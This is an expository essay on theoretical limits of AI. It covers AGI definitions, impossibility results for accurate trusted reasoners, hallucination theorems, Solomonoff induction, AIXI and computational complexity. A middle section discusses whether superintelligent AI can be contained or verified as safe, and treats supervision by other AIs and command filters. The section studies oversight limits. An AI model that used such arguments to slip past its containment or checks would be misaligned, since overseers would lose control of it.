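Some people describe AGI as a system that can solve any problem. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argued that this definition is "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". If "any problem" has no limits, it includes the halting problem, which no system can solve, however much data it is trained on. If the definition covers only a limited class of problems, then what counts as AGI depends entirely on which class is chosen. For example, chess tables give the perfect move in every position with seven pieces or fewer, so they solve every problem in that class, but nobody thinks they are intelligent.

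The first half of this argument is right, but the second half goes too far, because a limited class of tasks can still be demanding. For example, the tasks that an office worker can finish in a week exclude the halting problem but include many others. Majumdar's own remedy supports this point, since he wants any claim about AGI to specify the family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of success, and the budget of time, memory and computation.

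He also rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition because there is no standard human, no standard list of tasks and no agreed set of tools, and because people routinely fail at large sums that are trivial for machines. The term is vague, as he says, but a vague goal can still be achievable. No person can solve the halting problem in general, so a standard that people meet cannot require it, and by the universal definition no human has general intelligence. McCarthy thought the theorems were irrelevant for the same reason.

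### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Lucas's argument fails because people cannot vouch for their own consistency. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, avoid this difficulty by having people vouch for a machine instead. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at reasoning all at once, though any two of the three may go together. Their result, which appeared in its final form in 2026, is a theorem, so everything turns on the definitions:

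- **AI system:** it takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know".
- **Accurate:** it never makes a false claim. If it uses randomness, any answer that it gives with a probability above zero must be correct.
- **Trusted by a group:** everyone in the group assumes that the system is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
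- **Human-level:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system solves that instance with a probability above zero.

Their main task is to determine whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Let A be the AI system, and suppose for now that A uses no randomness and always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan build what they call the Gödel program, which contains A and runs it on the Gödel program's own text:

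    if A(this program) = "well-behaved":  loop forever
    otherwise:  stop

The argument then has four steps:

1. If A outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and A has made a false claim.
2. A is accurate, so it does not output "well-behaved".
3. The program therefore stops, which makes it well-behaved.
4. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow steps 1 to 3, and so has a proof of the right answer, which A cannot give.

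The Gödel program is almost the same as Contrary, the program in the halting proof. That proof shows that every checker fails on some program. Panigrahy and Sharan add the person in step 4, who solves the very case on which A abstains.

A might use randomness or run forever on some programs, and a program that had to wait for A might never stop. The full version of the Gödel program therefore checks a record of A's run instead of running A. It takes a program P and a trace T, a step-by-step record of a finished run, and checks whether T is a valid record of A examining P and concluding "well-behaved". If not, it returns 0. If so, it runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns "Not" followed by P's output.

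Checking a finished record takes finite time, and the Gödel program runs P only when A has certified that P always halts. So if A is accurate, the Gödel program always halts. If some run of A certified the Gödel program, then the program, given its own text and the record of that run, would have to output "Not" followed by that same output. That is impossible, so the program would keep calling itself and never halt, which would make the certificate false. An accurate A therefore never certifies the Gödel program, whatever random choices it makes.

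Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, the task of finding a series of moves from a starting state to a goal, by treating a program's successive states as positions and halting as the goal. They also prove a version for finite networks. For any size T, there is a network of that size in which a short proof shows that one point cannot be reached from another, yet an accurate, trusted system that runs for less than roughly T steps must output "don't know". Because this version is finite, the objection that real computers have finite memory does not apply to it.

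How much does the result depend on the demand for zero error? A system that makes one mistake in a billion verdicts is not accurate in the sense of the definition, and the theorem places no limit on it. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore prove a second theorem for a weaker requirement, which they call calibration. If the system outputs "halts" with some probability above zero, then the program's own probability of halting must lie within 0.25 of that figure, and likewise for "does not halt". The new Gödel program runs A on itself again and again, as if testing a coin for bias, to find out whether A outputs "halts" more or less than half the time. If more, it loops forever. If less, it stops. The test picks the right side with a probability of at least 0.99. Let p be the probability that A outputs "halts":

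| p | Chance that the program halts | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | more than 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1, since the test rarely ends | between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | at least 0.99 | less than 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | nothing |

Only the last row breaks no rule, so a calibrated A never outputs "halts" for a program that almost certainly does. (The theorem states that A always abstains. The definition would in fact still let it output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, but that does not help it to the right answer.)

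This requirement is weaker than zero error but still severe. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, even if a few forecasts are badly wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan's version doesn't allow a bad miss on any program. Neither theorem applies to a system that is reliable on average, as a good engineer is.

The argument also depends on trust in A. Without it, a person can prove only that "if A is accurate, the program halts", and A can output that conditional statement too. The definition of trust lets the person drop the "if". When the trust comes from testing A on a million programs, the conclusion that the Gödel program halts is only as certain as the tests, so "provably correct" overstates its certainty.

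The definition of human-level also excludes every human. Suppose Alice must type whether a program will halt, and the program reads what she types. If she types "halts", it loops forever. If she types anything else, or nothing for an hour, it stops. If Alice is never wrong, she never types "halts", so her colleagues, who trust her, know that the program will stop. She cannot give that answer herself because giving it would change the outcome, not because she lacks intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan do not argue that human reasoning is superior, and they accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

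Panigrahy and Sharan's result is best read as a limit on guarantees. An AI that reviews code and must never be wrong will have to abstain on some programs that run that same AI and act on its verdict. The two researchers suggest that such programs may become less far-fetched as general-purpose systems spread. Training a new reviewer to handle the old one's Gödel program does not remove the limit, because the new reviewer has a Gödel program of its own, just as an amended halting checker still fails on some program.

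### Checking whether a program is safe

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied much the same reasoning to safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They assumed that a machine far more intelligent than any human would include a program able to run every program that a universal Turing machine can, on input as complex as the state of the world. They argued that strictly containing such a machine would require simulating it, which is infeasible in both theory and practice.

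No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmful. The proof is similar to that of Rice's theorem. A wrapper runs a given program in isolation and then does something harmful, such as wiping a hospital's records. The wrapper does harm exactly when that program halts, so a checker that worked on every program would solve the halting problem.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends this argument and tries to answer the obvious objections. Computers are finite, but he points out that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. If an AI rewrites its own code, no general method can tell from the current version's safety certificate whether the next version will be safe. Having a second AI supervise the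 first does not help either, because any supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would have to be one itself and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that only a narrow system that has stopped changing in any way that matters can have a lasting certificate of safety.

The reply is that an engineer only needs a proof about the program she intends to run, not a method that works for every program, and she can design that program to make the proof easy. For example, a wrapper that stops any program after ten minutes guarantees that it halts, even if nobody knows whether the program would have halted by itself. Similarly, if an AI's commands must all pass through a filter that allows only a short list of them, no command outside the list will get through, however capable the AI is. Linux's checker for add-on programs works on the same principle.

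The same policy can govern a program that modifies itself. The engineer can require each modification to come with a proof that a simple checker accepts, and discard the rest, including some that are safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses several such schemes and regards them as sacrifices, because each gives up some generality, speed or exactness. He is right, but he thereby concedes the main point, that a builder who accepts the sacrifice can have the guarantee. He also grants that a single fixed, finite system can in principle be checked, although the check may take impossibly long.

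Antivirus software is useful despite an undecidability result. In the 1980s Fred Cohen, an early computer virus researcher, used a self-contradicting program to show that no detector can recognise every virus without error. Companies went on to sell detectors that catch many viruses, and operating systems now limit what programs can do, including those not recognised as malicious.

The practical problem is still hard because of ordinary engineering difficulties, which would remain even if the halting problem were decidable. Unlike halting, "harm to people" has no exact definition that a checker could apply. A list of permitted commands strict enough to exclude all harm might also exclude most of what makes the AI useful. A large neural network is also not a program that somebody wrote with a proof in mind.

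Majumdar similarly applies Rice's theorem to intelligence itself. Whether a program is an AGI depends on how it behaves, so no procedure can correctly certify this for every program, and an AI cannot certify itself either. He infers that plans for AI to improve itself make no sense if they rely on such certification. Few of them do, and human researchers improve AI systems without it by testing each new version on tasks and keeping what works.

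### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent, confident statements that are false. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucinations. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

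Their proof lists all the models in question, at every stage of training, in one long column, and all possible questions along the top. The correct answers are then chosen to contradict the entries on the diagonal. In a small case where each answer is a number, one can take the diagonal entry and add 1:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
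| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on down the list, however long it is. If the correct answer to question n must differ from the answers of all models 1 through n, not only from model n's, then each model is wrong about every question from its own number onward, and so about infinitely many questions.

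The proof is valid, but the correct answers in it are whatever the models did not output, not facts about anything. The theorem establishes that for any model one can invent a world in which that model errs. Xu and colleagues infer that hallucination is inevitable in reality, reasoning that their formal world is part of the real one. But real facts, such as the capital of France, do not depend on what a model outputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not cover models that can look things up, since these get information from outside their training examples.

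A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. Suppose that it is wrong about every question longer than ten thousand words and right about all others. It errs on infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a billion is that long, users will hardly ever see an error. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, and that this is compatible with the result of Xu and colleagues. The amount of data needed may be very large, because their proof does not rely on any pattern in the right answers, so the data would have to cover almost everything that users ask.

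*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains hallucination statistically, without using undecidability. Its argument concerns base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, in which a network learns to imitate a large body of text. E is the number of false statements among the plausible ones of some kind, such as claims about birthdays. The paper treats the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/E. It then considers how well this judge would classify a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random.

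Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test. But the model produces any false statement that the judge accepts with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. A similar calculation covers the true statements that the judge rejects, and the two together give

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − small corrections

The corrections are small if false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is calibrated, meaning here that it produces the statements above the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. So a base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will state false birthdays. No pattern allows a model to work out a birthday it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate builds on Turing's idea that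 the share of items seen exactly once in a sample indicates how likely the next item is to be new.

Nothing in this forces a finished product to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and blame their persistence on the way researchers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that abstains. Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then gains by answering only if

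p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, that is, when p > t

The software verification contest already scores termination provers in much the same way.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues later tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced every model's errors but also its share of correct answers, so the method looked worse under ordinary scoring. When the researchers included the scoring rule in the question, models scored better with the method at every penalty for wrong answers. Without the method, all four had negative scores at the two highest penalties and would have done better by never answering.

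However, a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) estimates from simulated data that a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5%. Calibration is not enough to avoid this, because a model that assigns 75% confidence to every answer can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which quarter of its answers is wrong.

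Undecidability does matter here. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how much an error-free system can answer if it is allowed to abstain. Suppose a system always replies eventually, and correctly predicts the output of every program that prints either "yes" or "no" when given its own text. For any other program, it may reply "don't know". We can then write a new program that runs this system on whatever text it receives, prints "no" if the system predicts "yes", and prints "yes" otherwise. Given its own text, the new program prints "yes" or "no", so the system should predict its output correctly, but the prediction is always wrong or missing. Every error-free system that always replies must therefore abstain on some programs whose output anyone could find by running them.

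Imamura points out that this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate. It does not apply to subjects where a complete method exists, such as whole-number arithmetic with only addition. Users mostly complain about other kinds of errors, such as wrong dates and made-up references, which are easy to check and have nothing to do with programs that read their own text.

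Models also differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. Given the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. The theorem of Xu and colleagues applies equally to both models, so it cannot explain this difference.

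## A perfect general learner that cannot be computed

For each model, Xu and colleagues construct a world in which it fails. Other theorists instead define the best possible learner. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published an ideal method of prediction. Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), extended it to an ideal agent, now called AIXI, which also chooses actions. Both definitions fit in a few lines, but no computer can carry out either exactly. Some people conclude that general intelligence is simple and only computing power is missing, while others conclude that the obstacle is one of principle.

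### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose someone sees the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and wants to predict the next digit. Many rules fit the digits so far but give different predictions. Solomonoff's method takes every program whose output begins with those digits and gives a program of l bits the weight 2^−l. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs count most. The probability that the next digit is 0 is the total weight of the programs that print 0 next, divided by the total weight of the programs that print either digit next.

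Take the digits 010101 and four candidate programs, with lengths made up for illustration:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 8 bits | none, since the second digit was 1 | |
| Print 01 forever | 10 bits | 8/8,192 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 0 forever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 0 |
| Print 01 three times, then 1 forever | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |

The probability of a 0 is (8 + 1)/(8 + 1 + 1), or 90%. If a 0 comes, the last program drops out, and the probability that a 1 follows is 8/9. If that 1 also comes, only "print 01 forever" remains of the four. The full calculation includes infinitely many other programs, such as one that prints 01 a hundred times and then stops alternating, so the predicted probability never quite reaches 100%.

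The method learns fast. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. That program always fits, so the total weight of the fitting programs never drops below 2^−K. Whenever the predictor assigns a probability of a half or less to the digit that comes next, the total weight falls by at least half. It starts at 1 or less, so this can happen at most K times. For a ten-bit program, that means at most ten times, however long the sequence runs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives similar bounds for sequences that involve chance, and considers the problem of prediction solved if one ignores the computation required.

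Some programs print a few digits and then run for a long time without printing more. The table could also include a nine-bit program that has printed 0101 and has been calculating ever since. Its weight would be 16/8,192, more than all the others combined. If it eventually prints 0, 1 and then 1, the probability of a 0 drops from 90% to 9/26, or about 35%. If it never prints again, the probability stays at 90%. Determining which of these will happen is a version of the halting problem. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its estimate will eventually converge to the right value. But the estimate can change sharply along the way, and there is no general way to tell when it is close.

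A cleverer program could not carry out Solomonoff's method either. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), points out that for any predictor a computer can run, another program can run that predictor and print the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence on which the predictor gets every digit wrong. Solomonoff's method would learn this sequence, because a program generates it.

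### AIXI

AIXI deals with an environment in steps. At step k the agent takes an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which contains an observation and a numerical reward r_k. Its last step is m. AIXI treats the environment as an unknown program q that takes in actions and puts out percepts, and it chooses

a_k = argmax(a_k) Σ(e_k) max(a_k+1) Σ(e_k+1) … max(a_m) Σ(e_m) [r_k + … + r_m] × Σ(q) 2^−length(q)

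The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- Σ(q) 2^−length(q) is Solomonoff's weight. It adds up all the programs q that would put out exactly the percepts e_1 to e_m if the agent took the actions a_1 to a_m.
- r_k + … + r_m is the total reward from now until the last step.
- Each Σ(e) adds up the possible percepts at one step, and each max(a) assumes that the agent will then take the best action available.
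- argmax(a_k) picks the present action that leads to the highest total.

Past actions and percepts are fixed, so AIXI excludes every program that contradicts its experience. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something new when the expected gain from what it would learn outweighs the reward it gives up.

Hutter offered AIXI partly as a definition. He observed that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even stating those problems exactly is a challenge. With AIXI, he described all of them as problems of collecting reward in an unknown environment.

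AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It can still do badly in a particular environment. In Hutter's example, the first action leads either to reward forever or to none forever, and the agent has no way to tell beforehand which action does which. Whichever action an unbiased agent chooses, there is an environment in which it then never gets any reward.

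The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. This matters little for prediction in the long run, but it can matter a great deal for an agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a language in which AIXI gives a high probability to losing all reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary fixed behaviour. AIXI then keeps to that behaviour, so it never gathers the evidence that this belief is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that such cases refuted a conjecture that AIXI always ends up acting optimally, and that added exploration can alleviate the problem. So even with unlimited computing, the designer would still have to choose a suitable language.

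Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no computer can run AIXI, with an argument much like the one about Contrary. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Then one could build an environment that contains the program, gives no reward while the agent does what the program would do, and gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight w above zero. As AIXI keeps following its own policy without reward, it learns to expect almost nothing from continuing, and eventually less than w. Deviating would bring at least w on average, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its actions.

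Leike and Hutter also measured how uncomputable AIXI is. As originally defined, it cannot be computed even by a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, partly because no such program can always determine whether two actions are exactly equally good. Such a program does exist if one accepts an action within a small margin of the best and counts rewards received before an environment ends, but it has no general way to signal that its current answer is good enough.

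### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps of computation for each action. It works as follows:

1. Go through every string up to a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits, and cut off any that use more than t steps.
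3. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Each one proposes an action and states how much reward it can secure.
4. Take the action with the highest stated reward, observe the result, and go back to step 3.

The proofs in step 1 prevent a worthless program from winning by predicting an enormous reward. AIXItl therefore does at least as well, by this measure, as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

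There are about 2^l programs to run, so each action takes about t × 2^l steps. The table assumes that t is a billion and that the computer performs a billion billion steps per second.

| l | Programs to run | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | about a billion | 1 second |
| 50 bits | about a million billion | 13 days |
| 100 bits | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. Turing estimated that a program able to hold a conversation would be 10^9 bits long, and for that length the factor 2^l has about 300 million digits. AIXItl must also search for proofs once, at the start. By Hutter's formula, ignoring constant factors, proofs of only 200 bits would take about 10^39 years on the same computer. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes AIXItl as computable in principle but "completely unrealistic to compute".

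The proof requirement also means that AIXItl would reject a program that acts well if nobody can prove that it will. Hutter doubted that there is a large gap between acting well and being able to justify the actions. Trained neural networks suggest that there is, because they often act well although nobody knows how to prove much about the reward they will earn.

### What people have built from the theory

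Working approximations do not consider every program. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues restricted AIXI to a family of simple prediction rules and estimated the value of actions by sampling possible futures instead of adding up all of them. Their agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. Others have chosen between statistical models by preferring short descriptions.

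Language models may be the largest descendants of this theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, argues that the first stage of training can be seen as an approximation of Solomonoff's method with limited resources. This stage rewards a network for giving a high probability to the text that comes next. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can encode likely text in few bits, and Solomonoff's method is in effect the best possible compressor. On this view, adding planning and search to such a predictor follows AIXI's recipe.

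The resemblance is real, but it does not show that the theory produced the systems. Genewein and colleagues say that this theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that their argument for how far present methods can go is neither complete nor conclusive. They also compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains how engines work but not how to build a modern one.

### Whether infinite computing would make AI easy

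Hutter wrote that AIXI reduces the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions", though he called these questions highly complicated and thought that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult. On this view, AIXI supports the practical explanation, since the goal is clear but achieving it takes too much computation. On the opposite view, more computing cannot be what is missing, because no finite amount can run AIXI.

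In a 2016 online argument, an enthusiast wrote that with infinite computing power a few lines of code would give human-level AI, apart from some vagueness about its goals, and that the hard part is defining the problem and fitting the solution to real constraints. A critic replied that AIXI is uncomputable, and that even with unlimited memory and a computer that could perform any finite number of instructions instantly, nobody would know how to make it intelligent. The enthusiast answered that AIXI is uncomputable only on finite machines. The critic replied that "uncomputable" already allows for unlimited memory and time. Running AIXI would mean completing infinitely many steps, and a machine that could do that could also solve the halting problem. The enthusiast then suggested pruning away the complicated programs, but the critic said this would be an approximation with no guarantee of intelligent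 behaviour. They did not reach agreement.

The critic was right about what the word means but went too far about the instant computer. AIXItl needs only a finite number of steps, so that computer could run it with l set to a billion, and Hutter's theorem would apply. People would know what to try, although somebody would still have to supply the rewards and choose a sensible programming language, and the agent would still have to gather its experience in real time.

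Neither reading explains why AI progress was slow. Only the perfect agent is uncomputable, and as McCarthy said, AI does not need perfection. AIXItl is impractical because trying every program takes too much computation, which is a reason to look for methods that avoid this.

Hutter considered whether uncomputability might matter in a deeper way. He called Penrose's argument clever and nearly convincing, but thought it had loopholes and that the part of the world relevant to people seems mainly computable. He took another possibility more seriously. The first n binary digits of a number called Ω contain the answers to about 2^n undecidable questions, and evolution, through enormous trial and error, might have built something like these digits into human genes. A simple definition of intelligence would then never lead to an efficient program, because it would lack this crucial information.

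It is hard to believe that evolution found Ω itself. The time needed to calculate its digits grows faster than any computable function, so evolution would have found only the first few, and people show no special ability to solve halting problems. Evolution may plausibly have found other useful information that would take a great deal of computation to find again. The difficulty would then be one of computation and data, and researchers can recover some of that information by training models on what people write and do.

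### Legg's theorem

Legg proved that no short, elegant program can do nearly as well as Solomonoff's method, which cannot be computed. He required only that a predictor eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, and he allowed it unlimited time and data. Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 succeeds on any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however irregular its beginning. But every predictor fails on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what it predicts, and a program only slightly longer than the predictor can print that sequence. So a predictor that learns every sequence that programs of up to n bits can print must itself be at least about n bits long.

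Such predictors exist, and they need only be slightly longer than n bits. Legg's construction stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever, which lets the predictor detect when it has found them all. But no algorithm can calculate this number for every n, so the proof that these predictors exist does not show how to build them.

Beyond some value of n, nobody can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence up to n bits. Suppose a program searched through all possible proofs until it found such a proof for some predictor, then printed that predictor. The program would be a short description of the predictor, since it needs little more than the rules of proof and the number n, and even a million takes only twenty bits to write down. But a predictor this strong has no description much shorter than n bits. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never finds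 a proof. Legg estimated that the limit is reached at an n of around 1,000, or 125 characters of text. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", and that the same holds for agents, because choosing actions requires predicting their results.

AI did develop that way, but not because of the theorem. The theorem concerns predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including some that take an enormous amount of computation to generate. Legg also showed that if a program can produce a sequence's nth digit within 2^n steps, one fixed, short predictor learns it. Speech, weather and traffic are probably no harder to generate than that. The short predictor is useless in practice only because it tries all programs of up to n bits, which takes exponentially long.

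Under the theorem, training could still produce a very general predictor, but no one could prove that it was one. The theorem also implies that most of such a predictor's strength has to come from the data. The code that trains a network is short, and a short program working from little data can only produce something with a short description, which a very general predictor does not have.

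## Problems that are solvable in principle but too costly

AIXItl is impractical because the number of programs it must try doubles with every extra bit of length. Computer scientists call this kind of growth a combinatorial explosion, and it affects much simpler programs too. If a household robot has ten possible actions at each moment and plans by trying every sequence of actions, at a billion sequences per second, it needs ten seconds to check all ten-step plans and more than 3,000 years to check all twenty-step plans.

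| Steps in the plan | Possible plans | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | about 3,200 years |
| 30 | 10^30 | about 32 trillion years |

A robot can easily need thirty steps to make a pot of tea. If it has ten possible actions at each step and searches every plan, a computer a thousand times faster would let it search plans only three steps longer in the same time.

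James Lighthill, whose 1973 survey led Britain to cut its funding for AI, named combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He argued that programs that solved small puzzles failed on larger ones because the number of ways to combine facts grew explosively as researchers added more. He credited the success of other programs to knowledge of the particular problem that people had built in, such as a chess player's sense of which positions are good.

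Lighthill was right about programs that search blindly, but the number of candidates does not determine how hard a problem is. Twenty names can stand in 2.4 billion billion different orders, as many as the delivery driver's twenty addresses, yet a computer can put them in alphabetical order with at most 69 comparisons. Good judgement about which candidates to examine also reduces the work. The board game Go offers about 250 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead means examining some 240 trillion sequences. A player who considers only the five most promising moves each time examines 15,625. AlphaGo learned which moves were promising from records of human games and from playing against itself, whereas people had built this kind of knowledge into earlier programs by hand.

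### What NP-hardness means

Complexity theorists separate problems like sorting from problems like the delivery round by asking how the running time grows with the size of the input, n. They count a method as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a fast method can check. For example, it may be hard to find a round shorter than 100 kilometres, but it is easy to check a proposed round by adding up its distances.

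The standard example of a hard problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether a list of yes-or-no variables can be set so that every rule in a given list holds. A rule might be "Ann works on Monday, or Bob does, or the shop is closed". With fifty variables there are about a million billion settings. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for SAT would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem with this property is called NP-hard. Cook's proof describes the run of any checking program as a long list of rules about yes-or-no variables, where each variable stands for one bit of the computer's memory at one moment. The next year Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-hard problems, including whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once.

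NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method for SAT fails on some inputs, but this doesn't establish which inputs those are or how often they come up. Some inputs are easy because of their form. If every rule offers only two options, as in "x or y", then setting x to false forces y to be true, which may force a third variable, and so on. If this chain leads to a contradiction, x must be true. If it ends without one, the computer can keep the values it has assigned and move on to the remaining variables. It can therefore solve even a long list of such rules quickly. With three options per rule, ruling out one still leaves two, so the computer may have to guess again before it can continue the chain.

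Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In June 2026, Lance Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity) that there was no viable approach to a proof. A proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including strange ones that do no searching. The only known way to handle fast algorithms in general is to simulate them, and theorists have shown that simulation cannot settle the question. Fortnow thinks that AI and other advances already deliver most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, without breaking the codes that protect private messages.

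### How people solve hard problems anyway

Programs called SAT solvers use the structure of a problem. A solver guesses the value of one variable and follows the forced consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses were responsible and adds a rule that forbids that combination. If each guess settles four other variables, a problem with fifty variables needs only about ten guesses, or 1,024 combinations. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a 2012 report by Jussi Rintanen on a planning program that translates its problems into SAT. One problem had 19.9 million variables and 70 million rules. The number of possible settings has about six million digits, but the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without undoing a guess.

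Approximation helps with route planning, which computer scientists call the travelling-salesman problem. Here is a simple method with a guarantee:

1. Find the shortest set of roads that connects all the addresses. This is easy, because one can repeatedly add the shortest road that joins two separate groups.
2. The best round, with one leg removed, also connects all the addresses, so the set of roads in step 1 is no longer than the best round.
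3. Walk along every road in the set twice, out and back, skipping addresses already visited. If skipping never lengthens the trip, the result is at most twice as long as the best round.

Better methods come much closer. According to Gwern, researchers have found the shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, which is at most about 47 extra metres on a 100-kilometre tour. They can tell how large the gap could be without knowing the shortest tour, because an easier version of the problem, which also allows some impossible tours, gives a minimum length for any real tour.

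Randomness is a third resource. A common test for prime numbers wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so fifty independent runs bring the chance of error below 10^−30. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objected that randomness probably doesn't change which problems have fast methods, since many theorists expect that any problem with a fast random method also has a fast non-random one. The objection is fair, but random methods may still be simpler and faster in practice.

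People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that drives worse than a person does not need to improve if its owner puts barcode tags on the floor.

These methods do not remove every difficulty. A complexity theorist who posts on LessWrong as lazygraduatestudent agreed with much of Gwern's essay but pointed out that many problems are hard both in practice and in theory, such as predicting chaotic systems, which AI may never do really well. The commenter added that researchers can use complexity theory to tell when a method will not work. For example, exact inference in large Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so running a naive version of it on more computers will not produce AGI.

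### Whether complexity puts a ceiling on AI

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity theory to argue that AI systems will not rapidly design ever more intelligent successors. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70% of its own level. Gwern turned this and similar arguments into a chain of premises:

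1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or of similar difficulty.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except in small cases.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Slightly larger cases bring only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

If all five premises are true, even a very capable AI will change little. Gwern accepts the reasoning but rejects each one. The first two rest on confusing the worst case with the usual case and an exact answer with a good one, as the solvers and tours show. The physicist and former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold had similarly argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people. He cited chess and Go as the most impressive things AI had done. Gwern replied that chess and Go are computationally hard in this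 sense, and machines already play them better than any person.

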